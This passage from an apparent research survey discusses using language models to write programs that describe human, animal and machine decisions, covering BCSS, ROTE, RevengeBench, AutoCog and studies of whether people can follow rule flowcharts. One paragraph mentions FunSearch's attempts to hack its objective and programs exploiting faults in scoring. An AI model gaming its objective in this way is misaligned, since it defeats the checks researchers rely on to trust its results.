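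Finally, extending the language can make rules harder to read. Automatically invented predicates often have placeholder names such as `inv`. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) tries to solve this by having language models choose better names. However, a plausible but slightly wrong name may be worse than `inv`, because readers are less likely to check it against the definition. Definitions can also depend on other definitions. The poker rule for a straight uses `has_consecutive_ranks`, which uses `min_rank`, `max_rank` and `has_duplicate_rank`, so a reader must check four definitions to verify this apparently simple rule.

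## Using language models to write the programs

A language model can write whole programs as well as missing predicates. Logical Program Policies tries predicates in an order that the grammar sets without using the data. A language model instead reads the recorded decisions, then writes programs that might have produced them. A computer runs each program on the recorded situations and keeps those that make the same choices.

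An early system of this kind was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind built in 2023 for problems in mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes FunSearch's targets as problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to evaluate. Evaluation is essential because language models tend to make things up. The same approach suits behaviour, since finding a program that reproduces a player's clicks may take a long search, but checking one takes only a moment. However, the check covers only the recorded cases, and the search is limited to programs the model happened to write.

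### A restricted language or Python

The model can write in a restricted language or in a general one such as Python. Mouselab players who stop after two 24s in a row show the difference. The predicates of Skirzyński and colleagues can't express this strategy, but Python needs only a few lines:

```
def next_action(opened):   # (node, value) pairs in the order of the clicks
    values = [value for node, value in opened]
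    if 48 in values or values[-2:] == [24, 24]:
        return "stop"
    return random_hidden_end_node(opened)
```

Python also has loops, counters and memory, so a program can describe a routine such as "follow the wall until it ends, then turn right" even if no one has designed a predicate for it.

That freedom causes three problems. A Python program can contain a table with one entry for every recorded state, which reproduces the record perfectly without describing the behaviour. The error floor from the last section is no longer useful as a warning, because Python can separate any two states that differ in any detail. And nobody can list all Python programs up to a useful length, so a failed search is very weak evidence that no good program exists.

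A restricted language makes it harder to write a program that merely copies the recorded decisions, and it is sometimes small enough to search exhaustively for comparison. It also gives every program the same set of operations, so a researcher can count how often people and machines use each one. But someone has to build the language, and the model has to learn it from the prompt.

### Editing a correct program

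LeGris and colleagues used a restricted language on a large scale to explain wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Their method is called Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis (BCSS). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape becomes blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer fits a program that makes the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but not the third.

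LeGris and colleagues took an existing language of 160 functions for these puzzles, which came with correct programs for 400 of the 800. For the other 400, the evaluation set, they had a language model write the correct programs. They assumed that a person's wrong rule is usually close to the right one, so the search starts from the correct program:

1. Give a language model the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong answer.
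2. Ask it to replace up to two, four or eight lines so that the program produces that answer. Collect five proposals for each limit.
3. Apply each set of edits and delete the lines that no longer affect the output.
4. Run the program on the test grid and keep it if the output matches the wrong answer.

In the example, replacing "least common" with "rightmost" is enough.

LeGris and colleagues removed blank grids, copies of grids in the puzzle and answers that were almost right, which left 6,261 unique wrong grids in the human data. BCSS reproduced 49.1% of attempts if, to allow for slips of the mouse, up to two cells may differ on grids of ten or more cells. Counting only exact matches, the share is 42.7%.

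For comparison, LeGris and colleagues tried every single-line edit of the 400 hand-written programs. This produced over 16 million candidates, took about 16 hours on 52 processor cores and reproduced 25.8% of the attempts on those puzzles. BCSS reproduced 52.5% from about 40,000 proposals. The gain must come mainly from edits to several lines, since the exhaustive search had already covered the single-line ones. The programs BCSS found needed at least 2.8 edits per error on average. An average program allows about 42,000 single-line edits, so trying every pair of edits across all 400 programs would require running at least 350 billion candidates.

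### How much a match proves

Each BCSS program has to match only one answer, which the language model receives before writing the program. The limit on edits helps prevent the program from simply storing that answer. Picking one of 42,000 edits takes about 15 bits, so three edits take about 46, while an arbitrary 10-by-10 grid in ten colours takes 332. If three edits reproduce a large and very different wrong answer, that answer must therefore share a lot of structure with the correct program. The limit gives weaker protection for answers that are nearly right, because specifying three wrong cells and their colours takes only about 27 bits, which two edits could encode.

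The worked examples provide another check, because a rule that someone inferred from them should fit at least one. LeGris and colleagues ran their programs on these examples and found that only 22.6% of the modelled attempts had a program that got any of them right. In some of the other attempts, the person may have understood the rule but carried it out badly on the test grid. But a program can also produce the same wrong grid by a method the person never used, and we can't tell which happened from the final grid alone.

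On the 400 puzzles with hand-written programs, when a program fit only some of the examples, it fit the first one or the first few in 41.0% of cases and the last ones in 17.0%. People may test a rule on the examples in order and stop too early. LeGris and colleagues also suggest that the pattern could arise because puzzle designers tend to put the simplest examples first.

The earlier comparison of program lengths (19.1% shortening for wrong answers, 5.2% for correct answers as a control) covered only the puzzles with hand-written programs. The difference was larger on the evaluation set, 24.3% against 2.7%. The control probably doesn't remove all of the method's bias towards short programs, because the model has to change the program to produce a wrong answer, and replacing a calculation with a fixed value makes every line of that calculation unnecessary. In one puzzle, the correct program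 tries eight rotations and reflections, and an edit that always uses the same one removes 14 lines. A better control would use wrong answers produced by arbitrary changes to the correct programs. BCSS also can't add lines, so it will tend to miss people whose wrong rule was more complicated than the right one.

### Machine errors and planted errors

LeGris and colleagues also applied BCSS to 4,166 wrong grids from two language models, counting each model setting separately. They ran one model at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

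| Model | Puzzles solved | Wrong attempts reproduced | Shortening beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 points |

The last column covers the 56 puzzles that people and every model setting got wrong at least once. People solve about 60% of the puzzles on a single attempt. The three GPT-OSS rows are the most informative because they differ only in reasoning effort. With less reasoning, the model's mistakes correspond to shorter rules.

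LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors using counts of the functions that the programs added or removed. Given a human error and a machine error from the same puzzle, the classifiers ranked them correctly 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Programs for machine errors added arithmetic more often, while those for human errors more often skipped a drawing or colouring step. For the two strongest settings, the classifiers did not reliably beat guessing. People and models still tended to fail on different puzzles, so the models aren't good stand-ins for people even when they make similar kinds of mistake.

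To test whether BCSS recovers the right program, LeGris and colleagues planted known mistakes in correct programs and checked 148 of them by hand. With up to three edits allowed, BCSS reproduced all but one of the wrong grids. But it found the planted program itself only about two-thirds of the time, and otherwise found a different program with the same output. For example, the correct rule might expand each cell into a 3-by-3 square of a new colour, while in the wrong answer the central cell keeps its old colour. The person who gave that answer may have recoloured only the background cells, or may have drawn the ring and forgotten the middle.

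This matters for the study's claims about kinds of mistake. A language model sorted the programs into categories, and the largest, at 45.2% of modelled human attempts, was using the wrong attribute, such as position instead of frequency. On the planted errors, the full procedure gave the right category 76.4% of the time. Real errors are probably harder to categorise, because 124 of the 148 planted ones changed only a single line. The test also doesn't explain why BCSS failed to reproduce half of the human errors, since the planted errors were all designed to be ones BCSS could reproduce.

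### Predicting the next move with Python programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses Python programs for a different purpose, predicting what someone will do next. In its method, ROTE, a language model reads a short record of moves and writes 30 programs that might explain them. ROTE then weights each program by its prior times its likelihood, as Logical Program Policies does, with an error rate for moves the program gets wrong.

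With six possible moves and an error rate of 0.1, each additional correct prediction multiplies a program's likelihood by 0.9/0.02, or 45. A program that gets 18 of 20 moves right is therefore about 91,000 times as probable as one that gets 15 right, if their priors are equal.

Their priors are rarely equal, because a program's prior is the probability the language model assigned to its text when writing it. Every additional token, a word or piece of a word, lowers that probability. If each token had a probability of 0.8, a program with 50 more tokens would have a prior about 70,000 times lower, which nearly cancels the advantage of three more correct predictions. Unusual code also lowers the prior. The language model therefore affects the result both by generating the programs and by setting their weights.

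Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on three kinds of behaviour. The first came from ten scripted agents that patrolled in various patterns or carried coloured blocks in a small grid world. The second came from ten people who acted out their own interpretation of the same routines. The third came from language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. The table gives the accuracy of the best version of each method.

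| Behaviour | Prediction | ROTE | Language model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents | Several moves ahead | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| People | Several moves ahead | 32.9% | 17.6% |
| Household agents | Next tool | 53.7% | 33.3% |

The grid world has six possible moves, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. A language model asked directly to predict people's moves hardly beat guessing. ROTE did much better, but it was still wrong two-thirds of the time. The language models had only 8 to 16 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably write better programs.

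Jha and colleagues also had 25 people predict the same behaviour, and describe ROTE's accuracy as human-level. Average accuracy did not differ significantly, but ROTE was better at predicting repetitive routines, such as moving up and down, and people were better at predicting goal-directed ones, such as carrying all the pink blocks to a corner. The people had also watched three extra examples of the agent's behaviour beforehand.

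Jha and colleagues also tested how much to restrict the programs, comparing fairly open Python with two stricter versions. In the strictest, the model had to describe a finite-state machine (a fixed set of states with rules for switching between them) before turning it into code. For people's moves, the three versions scored 29.6%, 31.0% and 30.4%, with standard errors of about two points. Jha and colleagues recommend the middle version for people, but these differences are too small to support that. For the household agents, open code clearly scored highest with one language model (53.7% against 44.0% for the strictest version). With another, the strictest version scored highest, though with much larger standard errors. The best amount of structure may depend on the model that writes the code as well as on the behaviour.

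### Testing a hidden policy by playing against it

ROTE can use only the behaviour that the agent happens to show. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) also lets the learner create situations that reveal more. It has 75 policies, hidden from the learner, for five games, including poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for food on a grid. Language models wrote all the policies, which range from 29 to 443 lines of code.

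The learner is a language model with access to a command line, and it must write one program that copies the hidden policy. In each of five rounds, it receives 20 recorded games between the hidden policy and other programs, and it has 30 steps to revise its copy. It can also write up to five opponents, called probes, and see how the hidden policy plays against them.

In one BattleSnake run, GPT-5 planned a probe that always followed the same order of safe moves, so that the hidden policy's preferences would stand out. It then looked for positions where two moves brought the snake equally close to food, which might be rare in games recorded at random. GPT-5 guessed that the policy discards unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and breaks ties in favour of vertical moves.

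Rahmani and colleagues score a copy by how far its actions in new games are from the hidden policy's actions. A distance of 0 means the actions are identical. Close actions get partial credit, so if the policy bets 100 chips, a copy that bets 90 makes a smaller error than one that folds. The main result is the share of the initial distance that the learner removes.

Δ = 1 − D_min / D₀

D₀ is the distance of a simple starting program and D_min is the lowest distance in any round. Across twelve language models, the average ranged from 33.8% for GPT-OSS-120B to 71.9% for GPT-5. Near-perfect copies were rare, at most 7 of 75. These averages slightly overstate performance because they use the best of five rounds, chosen by test score. Depending on the model, the final copy was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of the policies.

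The limits partly reflect the set-up. With other software tools and more reasoning, GPT-5.5 reduced its average distance from 0.15 to 0.08.

Probing made little difference for most of the models tested. Rahmani and colleagues ran four models with and without probes, and report an improvement in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game. In their table of averages, however, probing was better in only 12 combinations, equal in three and worse in five, to two decimal places. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained most, with its average distance falling from 0.26 to 0.20, while GPT-5 went from 0.16 to 0.15 and the other two hardly changed. Each probe is an experiment designed by the model, and weaker models often designed poor ones, such as one with an opponent that stands still. Repeated runs also varied a lot in three of the five games, so small differences in those games are weak evidence that probing helped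 or hurt.

Repeated revision seemed to help. Rahmani and colleagues compared it with a version of ROTE's approach, in which the model writes five programs after a single round and the most probable one is chosen. GPT-5's average distance was 0.23 with this version and 0.15 with revision and probes. However, five programs is few compared with the 30 that ROTE itself uses.

Imperfect copies were still useful. When other language models wrote programs to beat the hidden policies, the programs won more often if the models were given the copied code than if they were given only the rules of the game, and more often still if they were given the real code. But language models wrote both the hidden policies and the copies, so any patterns they share in writing game strategies would make these policies easier to copy. The same patterns might mislead a learner that is trying to describe a person's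 decisions.

### Evolving programs over many generations

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapted FunSearch to describe how humans, rats and fruit flies learn from rewards. In these learning tasks, the subject repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. A program has to turn the past choices and rewards into probabilities for the next choice.

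The search has two levels. At the outer level, a language model receives an existing program, a few others for comparison and their scores, and writes a modified version. At the inner level, the computer adjusts the program's numbers, such as how quickly old rewards lose their influence, to fit the recorded choices. The language model therefore doesn't have to guess these numbers, and a badly chosen learning rate doesn't cause a good idea to fail. Programs that predict well become starting points for later ones.

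For all three species, the discovered programs outperformed the best existing models. In *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), a thread about the work, Castro explains that the team chose the final programs mostly for accuracy, although the search also produced simpler ones. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) gives more weight to readability, searching for programs that are both accurate and simple.

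Wang and colleagues took the same approach to rock-paper-scissors, using AlphaEvolve instead of its predecessor FunSearch. In their data, 411 people played 300-round games against 15 computer opponents, making 129,087 choices in all. Four language models played the same opponents, making 90,000 choices each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. The best evolved programs predicted people about as well as a recurrent neural network did, and predicted those three models better than the network did.

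Wang and colleagues then compared the simplest programs that predicted almost as well as the best. All included a component that tracks the opponent's habits. The program for humans counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models use a 3-by-3 table to count how often each move follows each other move. The program for GPT-5.1 uses a 3-by-3-by-3 table.

Suppose an opponent nearly always cycles from rock to paper to scissors. It plays each move a third of the time, so simple counts don't help predict the next one. The 3-by-3 table shows that paper nearly always follows rock. Wang and colleagues conclude that the three models win more because they keep a more detailed record of what the opponent does.

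This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the size of one component doesn't determine what the whole program can learn. The human program also contains a table that stores the value of each move given both players' previous moves. This table could come to hold a high value for scissors after the opponent has played rock, which would let the program exploit the same cycle without a detailed model of the opponent.

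The evidence that people and models behave differently is stronger. The human program predicted the models' choices less well than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true, even after the computer refitted the numbers each time. That result doesn't depend on the components' names. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide. The programs describe average players, so describing an expert might require a more detailed program.

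### What the language model adds to the result

A person who writes a DSL decides in advance which descriptions are possible. A language model also influences which descriptions a search finds, but its influence is harder to inspect than a list of predicates. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that search with language models inherits biases from their training data. Wang and colleagues see the models' ability to draw on existing theories of strategic behaviour as an advantage, but it also means that familiar theories will turn up often. In their searches, nearly all the best programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro included a standard form of learning from rewards. The players may learn this way, or the programs may reflect how the literature usually describes learning.

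The starting program also affects the result. Kwon and colleagues began some searches with an established psychological model and others with a null model. In a planning task, starting from the established models led to better programs, with an average BIC of about 221 compared with 241 (lower is better). It led to worse programs in the learning task (74.5 compared with 70.6) and the memory task (56.0 compared with 52.0). A good starting program saves work, but it can also keep the search close to an idea that should be abandoned. Running the search from several starting programs, and with models from different developers, would show which features of the resulting programs don't depend on those choices. LeGris and colleagues note that they used models from one family both to write the programs and to classify the errors, so a bias in that family could affect both steps.

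Memorised cases are a bigger danger when the record is short. A program of a few dozen lines that fits 129,087 choices can't hold many of them, whereas one that fits 20 moves can easily list the exceptions one by one. A memorised case can also be written as a condition that happens to pick out a single awkward state, such as "if the agent is in column 7 and holds no block". Counting how many recorded decisions each condition affects is an easy way to find these, since a condition that matters for only one decision has no support beyond that case. Programs can also exploit faults in the scoring. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) mentions FunSearch's attempts to hack its objective, and Kwon and colleagues address the same problem by checking that programs don't read the current or future choices.

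Misleading names are the subtlest risk, because readers rely on names that have no effect on how the program runs. Jha and colleagues print a program that ROTE inferred in the grid world, with three states named `IDLE`, `MOVE` and `INTERACT`. In `IDLE`, the program usually picks a random direction and moves at once. It returns to `IDLE` after every action, so the three states carry no memory from one turn to the next. A reader who looked only at the names would expect the agent to wait before deciding to act. In another case, the language model described a patrolling agent as exploring at random, and in a third it invented a "charge" state for an agent that had no such ability.

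Running the program can't reveal a misleading name, since `IDLE` and `STATE_1` produce the same moves. A simple test is to replace all the names with neutral ones, delete the comments and ask someone to describe what the code does. If the word "opponent" appears only in a variable name, and "recent moves" would describe that variable just as well, the claim that the player models an opponent needs other evidence.

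## Testing a description on new cases and on people

Giving a program's variables neutral names tests its wording, but testing whether the program is right requires decisions that weren't used to find it. Roughly from weakest to strongest, a researcher can use held-out decisions, decisions in new environments, cases where rival descriptions predict different decisions, and cases where one feature of the situation has been deliberately changed.

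### Held-out rounds and new environments

The easiest test is to check a rule on held-out rounds from the same record, which helps rule out rules that fit by chance. But this test can't distinguish between two predicates that coincide throughout the game, such as "is an end node" and "is three steps from the start" in Mouselab. A rule that uses the wrong predicate will pass no matter how many rounds the researcher holds out, and the error can only show up in a new environment where the two predicates differ.

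The same problem arises in the grid puzzles, where a few worked examples can fit more than one rule. LeGris and colleagues found that, for 1.7% of the wrong attempts they could model, a program gets every worked example right and also produces the person's answer on the new grid. They call these programs alternative rules and say they are arguably as valid as the intended ones.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) computed the best policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs before its fuel runs out. They trained 100 neural networks to imitate it from the same data, varying only the random seed. They then used a model checker, which works through every state a policy can reach, to compare the networks. They found that 82 behaved identically and always finished the five jobs. Finally, they gave five of these 82 networks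 longer shifts. The table shows the probability of finishing all the jobs.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |

These networks all behave the same way on five jobs, so a formula that describes one of them perfectly there describes them all. On seven jobs they differ so much that the formula must be badly wrong about some of them. The training data stopped at five jobs, so the networks' erratic behaviour beyond that is not very surprising, but a formula fitted to the same data has no better basis for predictions about the sixth job.

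### One new click

Suppose a Mouselab player always opens end nodes and stops at a 48. Two rules fit this player equally well:

- Stop at the best possible prize.
- Stop at any prize of 40 or more.

In the recorded game, 48 is the best prize and also the only one above 40. Every click therefore has the same probability under both rules, so more rounds of this game would not distinguish them.

The researcher now changes the end-node values to −96, −48, 48 and 96 and tells the player. The player's first click reveals a 48. The threshold rule then permits only stopping, while the best-prize rule permits only a click on one of the five end nodes still hidden. Under the earlier error model, with an error rate of 10%, the threshold rule gives stopping a probability of 0.9. The best-prize rule forbids seven options (stopping and the six inner nodes), so it gives stopping a probability of 0.1/7,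 or about 0.014. If the player stops, that decision favours the threshold rule by 63 to 1. If the player opens another end node, that choice favours the best-prize rule by about 20 to 1 (0.9/5 against 0.1/11).

Researchers have translated the predicate `is_previous_observed_max` in both ways. Skirzyński and colleagues' flowchart for growing stakes asks whether the last value was a 48. Becker and colleagues' instructions for planning a road trip refer to having found the lowest possible hotel price. Each translation is correct in its own task, but the resulting advice would differ if the prizes changed.

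### Finding cases on which rivals disagree

Logical Program Policies already keeps its 25 best formulas, which can serve as rival rules. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes how many near-best models there are, how much their predictions differ, and how much they rely on different inputs. The differences in prediction matter most for choosing a test. Formulas that agree in every situation of interest amount to the same description. When two formulas disagree somewhere, a computer can generate situations, run both formulas and select the cases where their predictions differ.

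A standard way to rank such cases is by the information that a choice is expected to give about which rule is right. For two rules that are equally probable beforehand and predict stopping with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

information = H((p₁ + p₂)/2) − (H(p₁) + H(p₂))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If both rules predict the same probability, the information is zero. If they make opposite predictions and the player never errs, one choice gives 1 bit, which settles the matter. If the player departs from the rule in 25% of choices, a choice gives only 0.19 bits, and at 37.5% it gives 0.05. Noisy players therefore require many more test cases, even if the researcher chooses the cases well.

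*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that automates the whole procedure. Language models write two rival theories as programs and design an experiment in which the programs predict different choices. After collecting the choices, AutoCog replaces the weaker theory and starts again. The participants choose between two products that several experts have rated, knowing how reliable each expert is. According to a theory called Take-the-Best, people follow the most reliable expert who rates the products differently. According to another, called Tallying, they choose the product with more favourable ratings. If experts with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.9 prefer product A and three experts with reliabilities of 0.6 prefer product B, Take-the-Best predicts A and Tallying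 predicts B.

In one demonstration, the simulated participants used neither Take-the-Best nor Tallying, but added up the reliabilities of the experts favouring each option. That rule also picks A here, by 1.85 to 1.80. But if only the first expert prefers A, it picks B, as Tallying does, by 2.70 to 0.95. The choices therefore fell between the two theories' predictions, and AutoCog replaced Take-the-Best with the weighted sum. An experiment designed to choose between two rivals can show that both are wrong if someone checks how well the winner fits.

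AutoCog still worked well with a fair amount of noise. When simulated participants departed from their strategy in about 25% of choices, its theories had a mean squared error of 0.011, similar to the 0.013 without noise. At about 37.5%, the error rose to 0.029, still below the 0.066 of its starting theories. Comparing rival theories doesn't help much until one of them is close to the truth, and AutoCog took longer to produce such a theory when the strategy was unusual. It needed up to 20 cycles instead of five to approximate participants who always followed a single expert or went against the majority.

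In a run with 250 people, the error of AutoCog's best theory fell from 0.093 to 0.0097 over five cycles, partly because AutoCog revised its theories to fit the accumulating data. AutoCog also proposed that each further increase in a rating affects choices less than the one before. Jagadish and colleagues put this proposal to a better test by registering its predictions in advance and running a study with new participants, which confirmed them.

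Two other projects chose their test cases in similar ways. Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, used information-based designs to decide among three theories of how people sort things into categories. In simulation, their system recovered the true theory, though less reliably in the hardest settings. *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) reports that models trained on behaviour in adversarially selected tasks had a much lower worst-case error on new tasks than models trained on random ones, despite using less data. In games, a learner can also create such cases by playing, as with the probes in RevengeBench.

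### Changing what should and should not matter

A rule also implies which changes to a situation would change the decision. The customs officer inspected 90% of the foreign parcels without an invoice and 43% of those with one. The rule "from abroad, without invoice" implies that adding an invoice would spare a parcel from inspection. But senders who forget the invoice may also pack badly, and the officer may be reacting to the packaging. Held-out parcels can't settle this, because missing invoices and bad packing would go together in them too. The researcher could take new foreign parcels without invoices and add an invoice to a random half. If the officer still inspects about 90% of both halves, the missing invoice is only correlated with the real reason for inspection.

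The opposite test changes something the rule leaves out. This rule has no condition about weight, so adding weight to a random half of the parcels should not change how often they are inspected. If inspections go up, the rule is incomplete.

The Mouselab player from the last example could take a test of this kind. Suppose the player opened another end node after finding the 48. The best-prize rule predicts this click, but a player who weighs costs would also make it, because another end node has a one in four chance of holding a 96 and so adds 12 points on average for $1. Neither the best-prize rule nor the original running rule depends on the price of a click. If the researcher raises the price to $20, the best-prize rule still requires another click after a 48, while a player who weighs costs should stop. Either kind of player would still make the first click, which is worth 36 points on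 average.

Such changes can rule out explanations that nobody has thought of, such as the bad packaging. But they require control over the situation, which is easy with a simulated game and much harder with a customs office. An artificial case may also be so strange that people abandon their usual habits or a network responds erratically, as the taxis did.

### Matching behaviour and computing the rule

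A rule that passes all these tests predicts what a policy does, but the policy may still make its choices in a different way from the rule, as Hoffman's two equivalent formulas illustrate.

Gross and colleagues looked for such differences among the 82 taxi networks that behaved identically. For each network, they ranked the inputs by how strongly a small change in each affected the output. Fuel came second for some networks, while for others the taxi's horizontal position came second and fuel third. The differences between the published rankings are mostly small, and sensitivity to an input is only a rough guide to how a network uses it. Still, because networks with the same behaviour had different rankings, their behaviour alone could not show which inputs mattered most in a given network. Gross and colleagues conclude that different explanations of the same behaviour can be equally valid.

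If the decisions come from a network, a researcher can gather further evidence by looking inside it. Suppose some internal signal is high whenever a 48 is in view. The network might compute this signal without using it. To check, the researcher can artificially raise the signal in a state that has no 48 and lower it in a state that has one. If the network stops clicking in the first case and carries on in the second, the signal affects the decision. That would support one predicate of the running rule. To show that the network combines its predicates as the formula does, the researcher would need to run similar tests on the others, separately and together.

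Decision times can help test a description of how people decide. A player who only checks whether the latest value is a 48 should take about as long to decide after five clicks as after one, while a player who compares all the routes should slow down as more nodes open. LeGris and colleagues also suggest think-aloud studies, in which people describe their reasoning as they work. Self-reports and decision times are each unreliable alone, as the psychologist's self-description in Hoffman's paper and the solution times in Siegler's study showed. A description of the decision process is much more convincing if clicks, times and reports all support it and each could have contradicted it.

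### Can people follow the flowcharts?

A correct description may still be hard for people to use. Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether people could use AI-Interpret's three flowcharts in four online experiments. In each of the first three experiments, one group played ten rounds of Mouselab with the chart on the screen and a control group played without it. The fourth compared the charts with feedback on performance.

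The table gives medians for two measures. *Click agreement* is the share of a player's clicks that the chart permits, with missing clicks counted as errors. The *expected score* is the value of the route that looks best when the player stops clicking, minus the cost of the clicks, so it does not depend on what the unopened nodes turn out to hold.

| Experiment | People analysed | Agreement without chart | Agreement with chart | Score without chart | Score with chart |
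|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Growing stakes | 157 | 46.6% | 74.1% | 33.25 | 36.80 |
| 2: Shrinking stakes | 146 | 44.7% | 65.7% | 22.85 | 24.45 |
| 3: Constant stakes | 119 | 33.5% | 54.0% | 4.00 | 6.20 |
| 4: All three, against feedback | 440 | 34.9% | 49.8% | 14.25 | 20.10 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in score in the second experiment (p = 0.14). Skirzyński and colleagues point out that people already tend to look at the nearest nodes first, which is the right approach when the stakes shrink with distance, so the chart had less to add.

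The third chart was the most complicated, and people got more help with it. They practised its terms beforehand and then saw its questions one at a time. The experiment took 51 minutes on average, and the analysis left out 30 of the 149 recruits because they needed four or more attempts at a quiz. Even then, only 25% of the chart group had an agreement with the chart above 80%. In the first experiment, which had the simplest rule, 48% of the chart group and 9% of the control group did.

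In the fourth experiment, the feedback group learned after planning whether their first move was on the best route, and had to wait if it wasn't. People given the charts did better than this group overall, and separately for growing and constant stakes. For shrinking stakes, neither agreement nor score differed significantly. The feedback was a fairly weak comparison because it covered only the route, not the clicks, so people had to work out which nodes were worth opening. The charts also stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment compares using an aid with learning from experience. It doesn't show how well people would have played once the chart was gone.

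The chart groups earned bonuses for following the chart, while the other groups earned them for scoring well, so the chart groups' higher agreement could reflect motivation as well as a readable chart. The scores are more convincing evidence of the charts' value, because the chart groups scored higher even though their bonuses didn't depend on their scores.

Skirzyński and colleagues translated the predicates in AI-Interpret's output into questions by hand and revised the charts after pilot participants commented on them, so people didn't read the raw output. The results show that people can use a carefully edited formula, but not that they can read the original.

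As printed, the agreement measure counts missing clicks by comparing the player with the strategy's average over 1,000 simulated rounds. If this happens round by round, a player who finds a 48 on the first click and correctly stops gets a lower score for clicking less than that average. Becker and colleagues later described a version that penalises only players who stop before finishing the instructions.

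### Step-by-step instructions and free choice

In the colour-coded task described earlier, Becker and colleagues compared a two-sentence procedure with the constant-stakes flowchart. The procedure's advantage was even clearer in the medians, with 92.0% agreement against 59.8% for the flowchart. The clicks would have earned 6.6 points a round in the procedure group and 5.5 in the flowchart group, but with such small groups the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Because the colours hid what the task was about, participants had no chance to understand why the instructions worked, so the experiment measures only how easily people can carry out instructions.

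The second experiment is closer to ordinary use, because people could ignore the advice and both groups earned their bonus through good decisions. This time the instructions came from the DNF2LTL algorithm, though they used wording that had produced the best compliance in pilot studies. The 109 participants planned road trips by looking up hotel prices, and chose among three mortgages by uncovering up to three interest rates. The advice was to look at the most distant hotels or the longest-term rates first, and to stop once the lowest possible value appeared.

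| Measure (mean) | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Road trip: agreement with the strategy | 27.9% | 49.8% |
| Road trip: score | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Mortgage: agreement with the strategy | 50.4% | 82.9% |
| Mortgage: cheapest option chosen | 46.8% | 80.7% |

All four differences are significant. This removes the objection about bonuses, but the experiment had no flowchart group, so it can't show that steps would work better than a flowchart in these tasks. Half of the planning in the road trips still didn't match the advice.

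Becker and colleagues say they can't tell whether people understood that the last stage matters most because its values vary most, or just followed the red text at the top of the screen. They suggest asking people for their reasons and testing their understanding. Another test would be to leave the advice in place but change the task so that the values of the nearest hotels vary most. People who understood the reason for the advice should then start to ignore it.

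### Predicting a policy and finding its faults

Someone can follow a chart perfectly and still have a false belief about the policy it came from, such as that the optimal player always opens exactly three nodes when the stakes shrink. None of the flowchart experiments tested whether people could predict what the original policy would do. To test this, an experimenter would show people the chart and a new situation, ask what the original policy will do, and check their answers against that policy.

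Finding faults is a different task and seems to be harder. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people logical specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The participants had to judge whether every plan that met a specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing evenly among the three answers. They tended to approve specifications, and were usually right about sound ones but usually wrong about those that allowed a defeat. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong.

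Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. So a format that helps people follow a rule may be of little help in checking it. A person following a rule needs one permitted action at a time, while a person looking for faults has to imagine all the behaviour the rule allows, including cases nobody has pointed out.

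Researchers seldom test claims of readability on people. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, and none had tested this with anyone other than its authors. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) also calls its job-scheduling programs human-readable but leaves studies with people to future work. One condition in these programs checks whether a weighted sum of five features, plus a constant, is above zero. Anyone with a calculator could work this out for a given case, but predicting when the condition will be true is much harder.

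Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers measure readability by computer. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues use the time a program takes to choose an action to represent the work of following it for one decision, and its size in bytes to represent the work of reading all of it. Before measuring, they "unfold" each policy into plain Python that runs one operation after another. Otherwise a single call to a software library could hide thousands of calculations, and policies of very different sizes would get nearly the same score.

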